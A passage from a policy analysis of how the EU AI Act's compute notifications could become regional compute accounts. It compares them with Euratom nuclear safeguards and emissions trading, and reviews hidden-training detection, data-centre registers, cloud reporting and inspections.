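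The developer could still lie about how it divided the hours. If it assigned all 86.4 million to the declared run and claimed a utilisation of 29 per cent, the account would balance. Accounts in chip-hours are therefore better at exposing a run omitted from them than one whose compute the developer has understated. To catch the false claim, officials would need records showing which chips worked on which job, preferably from somebody other than the developer.

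### What the remaining hours were for

The 23.2 million chip-hours might have gone to answering customers' questions, to failed experiments that the Commission doesn't count, or to an undeclared run. Some chips may have been idle or under repair. Officials can't tell these possibilities apart from the number of hours alone, so they also have to find out what the chips were doing.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the first systematic test of whether software can recognise training that an operator is trying to disguise. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveal the model's weights or training data. Across about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It recognised disguised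 training that ran on several chips at once at least 99.6 per cent of the time. When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, the detection rate for new disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. If all 23.2 million hours had been used for inference and the same error rate applied, it would flag about 710,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, the flagged hours would amount to about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. An official could therefore tell classifier errors from a large undeclared run, as long as the readings were genuine.

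That condition is the main weakness, because an operator who controls the chips can send false readings. When the developer is only a tenant, the cloud company takes the readings. This makes them more trustworthy, but the Office then needs the cloud company's help. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters, which it never does during inference. Their improved detector caught three of four disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule.

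All of this took place on a single H200 chip. A regulator would need physical access and probably someone on site to watch the probes, and the AI Office can't demand either. It could use Article 91 to ask a developer for the chip's own readings, but it would have to trust that they were genuine.

The distinction between training and inference also doesn't match what the AI Act counts. The Act excludes failed experiments, which look like training, and counts the generation of private synthetic text, which looks like inference. So even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference could only narrow down which hours officials should ask about. They would still need the developer's job records to connect those hours to a particular model.

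### Failures the AI Office could detect now

The AI Office's chance of detecting a false or missing declaration depends mostly on how large the falsehood is and whether the model is on sale in Europe. The confidence levels below are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested the Office with known false declarations.

| Failure | Confidence of detection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
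| No notification for a leading model on sale in Europe | High | The model's performance and the developer's spending are hard to hide |
| No notification for a model slightly above the threshold | Low | Test scores are too rough, and the cluster may be too small to notice |
| Compute understated by a factor of 10 or more | Fairly high | Test scores and ordinary records should both contradict the figure |
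| Compute understated by a factor of 2 or less | Low | The gap is within the normal disagreement between methods |
| An unreported run whose model stays in-house | Very low | There is no product to test, and often no duty to notify |

If a company used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but declared 9 × 10^25, its safety obligations would be the same, but compute accounts based on the declaration would omit 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as another developer's entire training run.

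In the low-confidence cases, the Office's best chance of detection at present is for an insider to identify the run and for the Office to then request its logs. Random requests for complete records could also deter developers from understating their compute. The Office could start making these requests under current law.

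## How closely does the AI Act resemble Euratom safeguards?

The AI Act resembles Euratom safeguards in its legal form but includes very little of their accounting. Under both, companies report directly to the Commission, which can penalise them if they don't. But the Act gives the Commission no inventory to check the reports against, no register of sites and no right to enter them. The table uses the nine functions from the opening section.

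| Function | Euratom safeguards | AI Act, for general-purpose models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Grams, by category of material | FLOP, counted for one model at a time | Partial |
| Register of facilities | Every installation, before it receives material | None | None |
| Opening inventory | All material on hand when the accounts begin | None for chips; older models have until August 2027 to comply | None |
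| Reports of changes | Monthly, even if nothing has changed | One notification per model | Weak |
| Independent measurement | Inspectors measure the stock; seals and cameras cover the gaps | The AI Office can request records and test the model | Weak |
| Physical access | Treaty right of entry at all times | None | None |
| Check for undeclared activity | Site descriptions, IAEA sampling and imagery | Whistleblowers, expert alerts, test scores of models on sale | Partial |
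| Published conclusion | Regular finding on diversion | None about compute | None |
| Sanctions | From a warning to removal of the material, but no fines | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; removal of the model from the market | Close |

### What the two systems have in common

The IAEA works through agreements with governments, whereas the European Commission deals directly with nuclear companies in the EU. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (Kilb, 2015) describes the Commission's powers as extraordinary and comparable only to those in EU competition law. The AI Act has since added another such case by giving the Commission exclusive powers over providers of general-purpose models. This is probably the most valuable similarity, because 27 national regulators with separate records would struggle to produce one regional account of compute.

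Euratom safeguards and the AI Act both use a unit that means the same thing for every company, but declared FLOP can't be added up across a region the way grams can. Uranium that moves between plants leaves one set of books and enters another, whereas the compute used to train a model stays in the original developer's total and also enters the total of any company that modifies the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The companies would declare 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which sum to 2.9 × 10^25, although the chips performed only 1.7 × 10^25 of the operations that count. Summing the notifications would therefore overstate the compute behind these two models, and would also miss all the work that the Commission's rules exclude.

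Both laws also require companies to declare things in advance. A nuclear operator's description of its plant lets inspectors decide ahead of time where to put cameras and seals. A compute notification gives the AI Office time to start talking to the developer, but the office has no site to prepare.

The duties to keep records look similar on paper. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* describes how Euratom inspectors check that a plant's declarations match its accounting records, that its operating records support those accounts, and that the operating records are consistent with the measurement points in the plant's declared design. The inspectors then verify the material physically. A compute figure has a comparable chain of documents, from the notification to the technical documentation to the training logs. The AI Office can ask for all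 of these, but it can't go on to inspect the machines.

Nuclear operators must show inspectors the original operating records and explain their accounting reports within three weeks of a reasoned request, unless another period is agreed. The AI Act sets no standard deadline for answering the Office. It requires the EU representative of a foreign provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, longer than the five years Euratom requires. But this documentation may contain only the final figures, so the logs behind them may no longer exist.

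The records also serve different purposes. According to the preamble to Euratom's agreement with the IAEA (available on the Latvian legal database likumi.lv), nuclear operating records exist to permit accounting "for the Community as a whole". Each record under the AI Act describes one model, and the Act does not assign anyone to add the records up.

### Uranium lasts, compute doesn't

If a scale at the fuel plant was faulty in March, inspectors can weigh the same uranium again in June, but nobody can measure a training run again. The chips look the same afterwards whether they performed 8 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A developer could in principle repeat the run, but for the 90-day run in the earlier sections that would take another 90 days on 4,000 chips. Repeating short segments, as Shavit proposed, is more realistic, but it works only if the developer saved copies of the model during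 training.

Records therefore matter more for compute than for uranium. An inspector can check the label on a uranium container by opening it, but can check a training log only against other logs, so anyone able to rewrite them all could falsify the account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware monitoring should follow the IAEA's standard, which is to make tampering evident rather than impossible. A seal on a uranium container won't stop a thief, but it shows the next inspector that somebody has opened the container. Training logs would need something similar, such as a digital fingerprint lodged with an outsider during the run.

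The contrast with uranium isn't absolute, because nuclear material changes too. In a reactor, some of the uranium splits into other elements and some turns into plutonium, inside fuel that can't simply be weighed. The European Commission's safeguards regulation therefore accepts calculated figures for these changes, which the operator must report by the time the used fuel leaves the reactor's accounting area. The supporting data can include the relationship between the power a reactor generated and the plutonium it produced. A developer that works out FLOP from chip time is doing much the same kind of calculation.

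But the reactor calculation leaves far less uncertainty. A reactor's power and fuel determine fairly closely how much plutonium it produces, while the same chip time yields three times as much computation at 60 per cent utilisation as at 20 per cent. Inspectors can also count the fuel assemblies before they go into the reactor and after they come out. The nearest equivalent for compute is the balance of chip-hours described in the previous section.

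### Sites in Europe and models sold in Europe

Euratom's rules apply to anyone who sets up or operates a nuclear installation in the EU, so each account is tied to a place, while the AI Act's duty to notify is tied to a product for the European market. The Act therefore doesn't cover a training run in Europe for a model sold only elsewhere. A Euratom-style register of European clusters would include that run, but would leave out perhaps 90 per cent of the world's AI computing performance.

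Officials hardly need to know where a model was trained if they only want to know which powerful models Europeans are using, but they need the register to find out whether anyone in Europe is hiding a large training run. The EU can require a company anywhere to report as a condition of selling in Europe, but it can send inspectors to verify those reports outside its own territory only if another government agrees.

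Euratom's rules also cover companies that never operate a plant. Carriers may accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt. Brokers who help arrange a supply contract must keep records of the parties, quantities, origin and destination for at least five years after the contract expires. The Commission can compare these records with the operator's own books. For compute, the equivalent businesses would be chip dealers, cloud companies and firms that resell cloud time. The AI Office can't demand such records from any of them when it is checking a model provider.

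Euratom also has a rule against splitting consignments. A plant must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing material for export if the consignment exceeds one effective kilogram, or if smaller consignments to one country may add up to more than that within 12 months. The AI Act serves the same purpose by adding up everything a developer does to its own model, but it has no equivalent for a chain of companies that each modify a model by less than a third.

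### Monthly reports and a single notification

Under Euratom safeguards, a nuclear operator reports every month even if no material has moved, so the Commission can tell at once when a report is missing. Under the AI Act, a company with no large model sends nothing, so the Commission can't distinguish it from a company hiding one unless it learns of the model some other way.

Regular reports also let the Commission reach a conclusion about the whole region. In 2024, both accountancy and on-site physical checks covered 99.94 per cent of the EU's more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025). The report adds that the safeguards found no evidence of diversion, and that they assure foreign suppliers that Europe is using their material peacefully. The AI Office publishes nothing comparable about compute. At present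 it couldn't, because it has no total for the EU's compute from which to calculate the share it has checked.

A finding of "no evidence" doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Kilb, who worked for Euratom, credits the Commission's powers with a record of no major detected diversion since 1958. But in 1968 about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate disappeared from a ship that had left Antwerp for Genoa, and most accounts say it ended up in Israel. Safeguards didn't prevent the loss, but the cargo had been declared under them, so an accountant could investigate why it hadn't arrived. A company that trains a model in secret leaves no missing shipment to investigate.

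### Is 10^25 FLOP a "significant quantity"?

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of each material, which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, allowing for losses during processing. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For uranium, the figure is based on the content of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. It is 25 kilograms if the uranium is enriched to 20 per cent or more, and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched. Moore says these figures are not the minimum needed to build a bomb, though people often take them to be. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

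Like the IAEA's figure, the AI Act's threshold is a single number used as a proxy for danger, and officials can apply it without testing for the danger itself. But the IAEA's figure is a target for inspectors, who should visit often enough that nobody can divert that much material between visits. A European plant with less than that, such as 7 kilograms of plutonium, must still account for every gram. The Act's threshold determines when developers must report, so a developer with a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to notify.

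A closer equivalent is the effective kilogram, which Euratom uses to separate holders with heavy duties from those with light ones, but even small holders normally appear in the accounts.

Compute also differs from plutonium in that it adds up only within a single model. Somebody who steals a kilogram of plutonium a year has a significant quantity after eight years, but eight separate models trained with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP each do not amount to one model trained with 10^25. A developer can, however, stop work on a single model and resume it months later. Euratom's accountants can treat one batch of uranium as interchangeable with another of the same kind, and the regulation sometimes lets a legal obligation move from one batch to an equivalent one, but a compute accountant has to know which model each computation went into.

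The comparison still shows what the AI Act would need if the Commission wanted to detect undeclared runs systematically. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that advisers gave the IAEA values for four parameters in 1977: the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm. The IAEA accepted the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The AI Act has a quantity, but nobody has set a detection time or either probability.

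Inspectors would have little time to detect a secret training run on a large cluster. With H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes about 73 days on 4,000 chips, 15 days on 20,000 and three days on 100,000. To arrive before such a run could reach the threshold, inspectors would have to visit the 4,000-chip cluster every ten weeks and the 100,000-chip cluster more than twice a week. For large clusters, visits could therefore only supplement continuous logging. Moore describes the same arithmetic for plutonium, where cutting the threshold quantity from 8 to 4 kilograms would mean inspecting about twice as often, at great cost to an agency that is arguably always short of money.

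A small unverified share can also be a large amount. The 0.06 per cent of Europe's nuclear material that did not get both checks in 2024 comes to about 320 tonnes. The IAEA counts 20 tonnes of depleted uranium as one significant quantity, so this would be 16 significant quantities if all of it was depleted uranium, and far more if any of it was plutonium. Likewise, if the AI Office verified 99 per cent of a regional total of 10^27 FLOP, the other 1 per cent would be enough for a training run at the threshold.

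The nuclear expert Ed Lyman, quoted by Moore, says the IAEA's figures for uranium have stayed the same since 1980. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, though Moore adds that any revision would also be politically charged. Nothing comparable fixes the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the regulator revise compute thresholds when capability tests show a model matching the best earlier performance with less compute. The paper proposes this for a worldwide mechanism to halt the largest training runs, a much more drastic purpose than accounting, but the method would also work for a detection target.

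Nuclear safeguards rules also become outdated, but more slowly than the AI Act's compute threshold. The European Commission's *New Euratom safeguards regulation* (2025) notice reports that an evaluation found the 2005 rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because of changes in technology and the industry. Those rules were replaced after 20 years. The leading AI models had already exceeded the AI Act's threshold before the duty to notify began.

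### Emissions trading as a rival model

The EU already accounts for something else that nobody can go back and measure. Since 2005, power stations and factories in its Emissions Trading System have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year and hand in an allowance for each tonne. Airlines and large ships joined later. Most plants don't capture and weigh the gas. They calculate it:

Fuel burned = opening stock + purchases − fuel passed on − closing stock

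Emissions = fuel burned × emission factor

A power station that starts the year with 20,000 tonnes of coal, buys 110,000 and ends with 30,000 has burned 100,000 tonnes. Burning a tonne of coal emits about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the station has emitted about 240,000 tonnes.

A national authority approves the plant's monitoring plan in advance. Each year an accredited independent verifier checks the report and normally visits the site. If the operator doesn't submit an acceptable report, the authority makes a conservative estimate of the plant's emissions. An operator that hands in too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances.

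Much of this emissions monitoring suits compute better than nuclear practice does. It treats calculation as the normal method, and it doesn't treat companies as potential weapons makers. The largest emitters must normally know how much of their main fuels they burned to within 1.5 per cent, whereas the Commission allows 30 per cent for a compute estimate. FLOP estimates may never be that precise, but an approved plan would fix the developer's method before the training run, so the developer couldn't choose a more convenient one afterwards.

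The feature of emissions trading most worth copying is its use of conservative estimates, which count uncertainty against the operator. Under the AI Act, a developer with poor records can use its best guess, and the uncertainty may work in its favour. Suppose the developer of the 90-day run could prove how many chips it used and for how long, but not their utilisation. A cautious official would assume 60 per cent, the top of the usual range, and enter 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25, which would give the developer a good reason to keep its logs.

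The comparison with carbon accounting is weakest at the emission factor, which converts the amount of fuel burned into carbon dioxide emitted. Because carbon is conserved, as uranium is, a verifier who knows the quantity and composition of the coal can calculate the carbon dioxide fairly closely, and can check the quantity against suppliers' invoices. In a compute account, chip-hours correspond to coal and utilisation to the emission factor, but utilisation depends on how well the developer's software runs. A verifier can confirm the chip-hours from bills and still be wrong about the FLOP by a factor of two.

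Operators also pay their own emissions verifiers, whereas the Commission recruits Euratom's inspectors itself. This could be a serious problem for compute, since verifiers' only customers would be a handful of developers, and many of the people qualified to do the work have been employed by those developers. Verifiers also check reports rather than look for undeclared plants. This would be a bigger limitation for compute because a cluster of 4,000 chips is not hard to hide, unlike a coal-fired power station.

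The EU's emissions trading system offers a precedent for covering activity abroad. It covers half of the emissions from a ship's voyage between a European port and one outside the EU, even though most of the voyage may take place beyond European waters. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the inclusion of foreign airlines' flights to and from Europe, but political opposition from other governments led the EU to confine the system mainly to flights within Europe.

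Al Ramiah and colleagues also draw a comparison with taxation. They liken the rules on compute to a tax code, preventive enforcement to payroll tax, which employers deduct before paying wages, and verification to an audit. In their view, "enforcement without verification invites covert circumvention". With payroll tax, the employer also reports the income, so the tax office can check the worker's own return against that report. A cloud company's report on a customer would allow a similar check on compute.

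Euratom's methods suit accounting for chips, while those of emissions trading suit accounting for training runs. Chips stay in place until someone moves or scraps them, so a register of sites, an opening count, regular reports of changes and inspections would all work for them. A training run uses compute over a period of time, so an approved measurement method, an outside verifier and cautious default values make more sense than a stocktake. A verifier would also need the chip count, because a report can be correct about every run it lists and still leave one out.

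### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of nuclear comparisons object that computer chips are ordinary goods. Few organisations have a use for enriched uranium, while AI chips are also used to forecast the weather, help design drugs and answer millions of harmless questions. If governments treat chips like bomb material, they may impose secrecy and licensing when they need only information.

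This objection has some force because Euratom's powers go well beyond accounting. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, companies need the Commission's approval for the techniques they use to chemically process spent fuel, and the Commission can require them to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in supervised stores. The Community legally owns these materials, although companies hold and use them. The AI Act doesn't require permission to train a model. A government could adopt Euratom's accounting methods without these controls, but it would have to say so plainly, because companies will reasonably suspect that a register of chips is a first step towards rationing them.

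A second objection is that a model's weights are easy to copy. Even if every chip were in its rack and every chip-hour accounted for, a stolen model could still be running on another continent. This is true, and no refinement of compute accounting would answer it. The accounts would show who could make such models and who had made them, but keeping the weights secure is a separate task.

At present, AI companies also mostly lack the commercial reason that nuclear operators had for accepting inspectors. Safeguards helped European nuclear companies buy foreign fuel and technology, because sellers wanted assurance about how Europe would use them. An AI developer that opened its logs to the Commission would gain little beyond access to a market it can already enter.

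*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* bases the case for compute governance on three properties, none of which requires AI to be like a nuclear bomb: large training runs need energy-intensive facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. Accounting needs only the first and third, so the objections about control and licensing are strong against a nuclear-style permission regime but much weaker against record-keeping.

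The comparison is most likely to mislead by suggesting that compute accounting could provide similar assurance. When the Commission reports no evidence that uranium has been diverted, inspectors have checked nearly all of the declared material on site. A compute account could show, at most, that the declared work plausibly explains the operating hours of the chips that officials know about.

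## What would turn notifications into regional accounts?

A regional account of compute needs a list of the chips in use and a way to connect them to declared training runs. EU bodies already hold parts of this list because they collect data on data centres for energy policy, cloud companies for cybersecurity, and the public supercomputers they help fund. These records were not designed to track AI training, and officials could match very little in them to a notification.

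### The data-centre energy database

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) has required data-centre operators to report to a European database since 2024. It applies to sites whose computing equipment has a combined nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough to run about 500 H100s, at roughly a kilowatt per chip, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would take about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The cut-off therefore covers practically any site in Europe that could host a run above that threshold, although newer chips do more work per kilowatt and will reach it sooner.

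It is too high for smaller general-purpose models. Training the open model BLOOM took nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the run used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is an average of 150 kilowatts.

By 15 May each year, the operator must report for the previous calendar year:

- the data centre's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date
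- whether the operator uses the site itself, rents space to customers with their own machines (colocation), or rents out the machines too
- the power demand of the equipment and the floor area
- the electricity used by the whole site and by the computing equipment alone
- water, waste heat, cooling and renewable energy
- server and storage capacity, and the volume of data traffic.

No field covers AI chips. The closest is server capacity, a benchmark score that an operator can look up by the part number of each server's ordinary processor. A server with eight AI chips could therefore have much the same score as one with none. The form also has no field for customers, and the regulation lets colocation operators collect any figures they need from their customers anonymously.

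The electricity figure sets an upper limit on a site's AI work. If the computing equipment at one site used 70 million kilowatt-hours in a year and every chip was an H100, the site could have run at most about 70 million chip-hours, or 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. An official could rule out a larger total but couldn't tell whether the site did any AI work, since a climate simulation can use just as much power. The figure also arrives late. A run from January to March 2027 would first affect a report due in May 2028, which would combine its electricity use with that of everything else the site did in 2027.

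The European Commission can see each site's entry but must keep it confidential. The regulation gives access to the Commission as a whole, so the AI Office can probably read the database. Using the database against a particular company would be harder, because the regulation's purposes are to rate sustainability and support planning, and the company could argue that a search for undeclared training runs serves neither purpose.

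Part of the database will soon become public. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published on 21 September, each large data centre will get a label grading its efficiency. Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the rules before they could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under a July draft, the first labels were due on 15 August 2027 and sites that support defence and civil protection were exempt, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

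The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), an earlier draft from March, included the operator, location and size category on each label. A cluster of 4,000 H100s would fall in the 2 to 10 megawatt category. If the final label keeps these items, anyone will be able to look up who runs each large data centre in Europe and roughly how big it is, which would provide most of a register of facilities but no information about their chips.

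### Cybersecurity registers and public supercomputers

The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data-centre companies to register with a national authority, which passes most of the details to a registry at ENISA. A company gives its name, type of service, addresses, contact details and the countries it serves, and must report changes within three months. The registry could help the AI Office find companies that rent out chips in Europe, but it doesn't record how many chips they have or who their customers are. It also leaves out data centres that a company runs only for its own use, so a developer with a private cluster may be missing.

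Allocation records for public supercomputers are the closest thing the EU has to a compute ledger. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU and participating countries jointly fund, allocates time on machines such as JUPITER in Germany. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A project using the whole machine at 40 per cent utilisation could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, though in practice many projects share it.

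An allocation record identifies the applicant, the machine and the amount of computing time, so it would give the AI Office a figure from a source other than the developer. EuroHPC allocates only the EU's share of the time on each machine, so the Office would also need the host country's records.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would add

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It still needs the approval of Parliament and the Council. Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for it and the gap between them. A regional total would be new, but Article 15 puts no reporting duty on operators, and the Commission could comply with estimates in megawatts that don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers.

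Articles 8 and 9 would create "frontier AI priority projects", in which at least three member states pool their computing time. The EU would have to at least match their contribution, as far as its share of EuroHPC time allows. If the countries contributed 5 million chip-hours on H100-class machines and the EU matched them, the project could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Public bodies would hold the machine records for the whole run, so it would be the easiest large run in Europe to verify and a good first exercise for the AI Office.

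The proposal would also introduce audits for cloud companies that sell to governments. A company that wants recognition at one of the three higher "assurance levels" must pay for an independent audit, and the auditor may use data from the company's IT systems, interviews and tests. These audits concern matters such as foreign control of the service, not what customers compute, but they would still give the EU auditors with access to cloud companies and some experience of their records.

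### Matching the records to a notification

| Record | Most useful content | Link to a notification | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy database | Operator, location, power demand, yearly electricity | Company name, if the developer runs the site itself | No chips or customers; rules limit its use |
| ENISA registry | Cloud and data-centre companies | Company name, if the notification identifies the cloud supplier | No quantities; private clusters missing |
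| EuroHPC allocations | Applicant, machine, computing time | Applicant's name | Public machines only |
| Capacity monitoring under the proposed Act | EU total | None | No company or site behind the total |

Company names are a poor way to link records because one subsidiary may sell the model, another may own the building, and a third may hold the cloud contract. Financial regulators dealt with this by giving each company a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, which can also link the company to its parent. If the notification and the energy database both used that code, along with a number for each data centre, officials could match a developer to its sites without guessing.

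The AI Office would also need legal permission to use the energy database, ENISA's registry and EuroHPC's records to supervise models. Lawmakers could grant it by adding a clause to the Cloud and AI Development Act. Without that clause, any fine that relied on matching notifications to these records would be open to challenge in court.

### What the United States tried

The American executive order of October 2023 went further than the AI Act in several respects. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, low enough to cover the largest version of ESM3. Companies also had to report the location and total capacity of any cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and an internal network faster than 100 gigabits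 per second.

The government required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting them every quarter and expected no more than about 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The order was revoked in January 2025, before that rule was final.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes from the order that governments can administer compute reporting and that reporting by cloud companies is feasible. The evidence for cloud companies is limited, because the detailed rules for them never got beyond a proposal either. It is clearer that the American system was less durable than an EU regulation, because a new president could cancel it in a day, while Parliament and the Council would have to agree to repeal the regulation.

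State laws since then have used compute only to decide which developers to regulate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California also requires them to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Neither law requires developers to report the compute used for a training run or owners to declare their clusters.

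California's bill SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to identify customers who bought enough compute to train one of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, left that requirement out. Politicians seem to give up reporting by cloud companies and cluster owners more easily than other parts of compute regulation.

### Additions in order of difficulty

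The table lists five additions to the AI Act's notifications, starting with the easiest. The costs are rough judgements, since nobody has published estimates for these exact measures.

| Addition | Legal route | Rough cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, sites and cloud supplier for each run | Delegated act under the AI Act | A few days' work per model | Developers that keep cluster sizes secret |
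| Outside verification of the estimate | Code of Practice, or an amendment to the AI Act | About €100,000 per model | Developers |
| Register of clusters in Europe | New duty in the Cloud and AI Development Act | An extra field in a yearly report, plus updates | Data-centre operators |
| Reports from cloud companies | New law | Low for large companies, which already keep billing records | American cloud companies and the US government |
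| On-site inspection | Amendment to the AI Act; agreements with other governments for sites abroad | About seven inspectors for 50 sites | Developers, cloud companies, some member states |

The Commission could add the chips, the sites and the cloud supplier to the technical documentation that developers must keep, without a new law. Article 53 of the AI Act lets it set methods for measuring compute and energy, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. It can also update Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, as technology develops. Parliament or the Council could block either change, and a developer might argue that the name of its cloud supplier has little to do with new technology. Developers hand over the documentation only on request, but the AI Office could request it whenever it receives a notification.

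With these details, an official could compare a run with other records. The 90-day run on 4,000 chips would use about 8,640 megawatt-hours. If the developer said it took place at a European site that reported using only 6,000 megawatt-hours for the whole year, either the location or the electricity figure must be wrong. This check would not reveal an understated run. The details are still the most valuable of the easy additions because they would cover training abroad as well as in Europe.

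Outside verification would test the estimate itself. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model under Article 92, but routinely checking every notified model would need a commitment in the Code of Practice or an amendment to the Act. If each check took 12 person-weeks at €8,000 per week, it would cost €96,000. At €2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run costs about €17 million, so verification would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the run.

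Energy policy may help create suitable verifiers. The European Commission's March draft added a field for data centres to report whether a certified third party had checked their figures. A review due by the end of 2028 will consider partial auditing of the database, according to Linklaters. An auditor already at a site to check its electricity could also count its AI chips.

### A register of European clusters

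A cluster register should start far below the American threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would take more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so a register starting there would leave out only very slow runs. It should record the number and type of chips instead of a single speed, because a chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision.

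Yearly reports alone would miss many changes, since a company could install 4,000 chips in June, finish a 90-day run and sell the chips before December. A better register would require operators to report within a month of adding or removing, say, 1,000 chips. An opening count would record the chips already installed.

The Commission could try to add a field for AI chips to the energy database by delegated act. The 2028 review is an obvious time to do this, because its scope includes performance indicators for computing equipment. But the underlying directive authorises a sustainability rating, and a court might reject a field whose real purpose was to supervise AI. The Cloud and AI Development Act is a better place for this reporting duty because lawmakers are still deciding its text.

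That proposal has two legal bases in the EU treaties. Article 173(3) lets the EU support industrial competitiveness but not harmonise national laws, so a reporting duty would have to rest on Article 114, which covers the single market. Lawmakers would have to show that a common register prevents real obstacles to that market, such as several countries setting up incompatible registers. They would probably have to leave out military sites, because national security remains a matter for member states.

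A second opportunity is a law on minimum performance standards for data centres. The Commission plans to propose it in the second quarter of 2027 and is taking comments until 14 December 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls performance standards premature and potentially harmful and asks for a phased approach. Its members are unlikely to welcome an added requirement to count chips.

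Operators may object less to a new field for chips in the energy database form they already complete than to a separate register. The European Data Centre Association welcomed the proposed Act's links to existing energy reporting, which it said could avoid additional administrative burdens, according to the trade magazine DCNN's *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. The association was talking about environmental standards, but the same reasoning applies to reporting chips.

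### Cloud reports and inspections

Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission. The AI Office could therefore cover most of the market by requiring reports from these three, which could easily afford to produce them. But the requirement would fall mostly on American firms, so the US government would probably treat it as an attack on them.

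The law could require a cloud company to report any customer that uses more than a set number of chip-hours at its data centres in Europe. The EU would struggle to impose that duty for a data centre in Texas, where the cloud company may not know whether its customer plans to sell the model in Europe. The EU could instead put the duty on the developer.

Financial auditors often ask a client's bank to confirm the client's balance directly, so that they don't have to rely on statements the client has supplied. A developer could likewise be required to have its cloud company send the AI Office the number of chips and hours it billed for a run. This would turn the voluntary submission of cloud data that Erben and colleagues suggested into a condition of selling a large model in Europe. It wouldn't help with a developer that owns its chips.

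Inspection needs the biggest legal change but not a large staff. The EU could extend the right of entry in Article 75a, which covers AI systems, to general-purpose models and to the companies whose machines they were trained on. Suppose 50 sites in Europe have enough AI chips to matter, and three inspectors spend a week at each one every year. If preparation and reports take as long as the visits, the work comes to 300 person-weeks a year, or about seven full-time staff. By comparison, the Commission wants 25 staff for the Cloud and AI Development Act.

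Inspectors could check chips against the register and logs against the notification, and copy the logs before anyone could change them. Inspections would be much less useful without a register, because officials wouldn't know which sites to visit or how many chips to expect there. This is a good reason to create the register first, even though inspection is the most obvious gap in the Act.

### Secrecy, cost and training abroad

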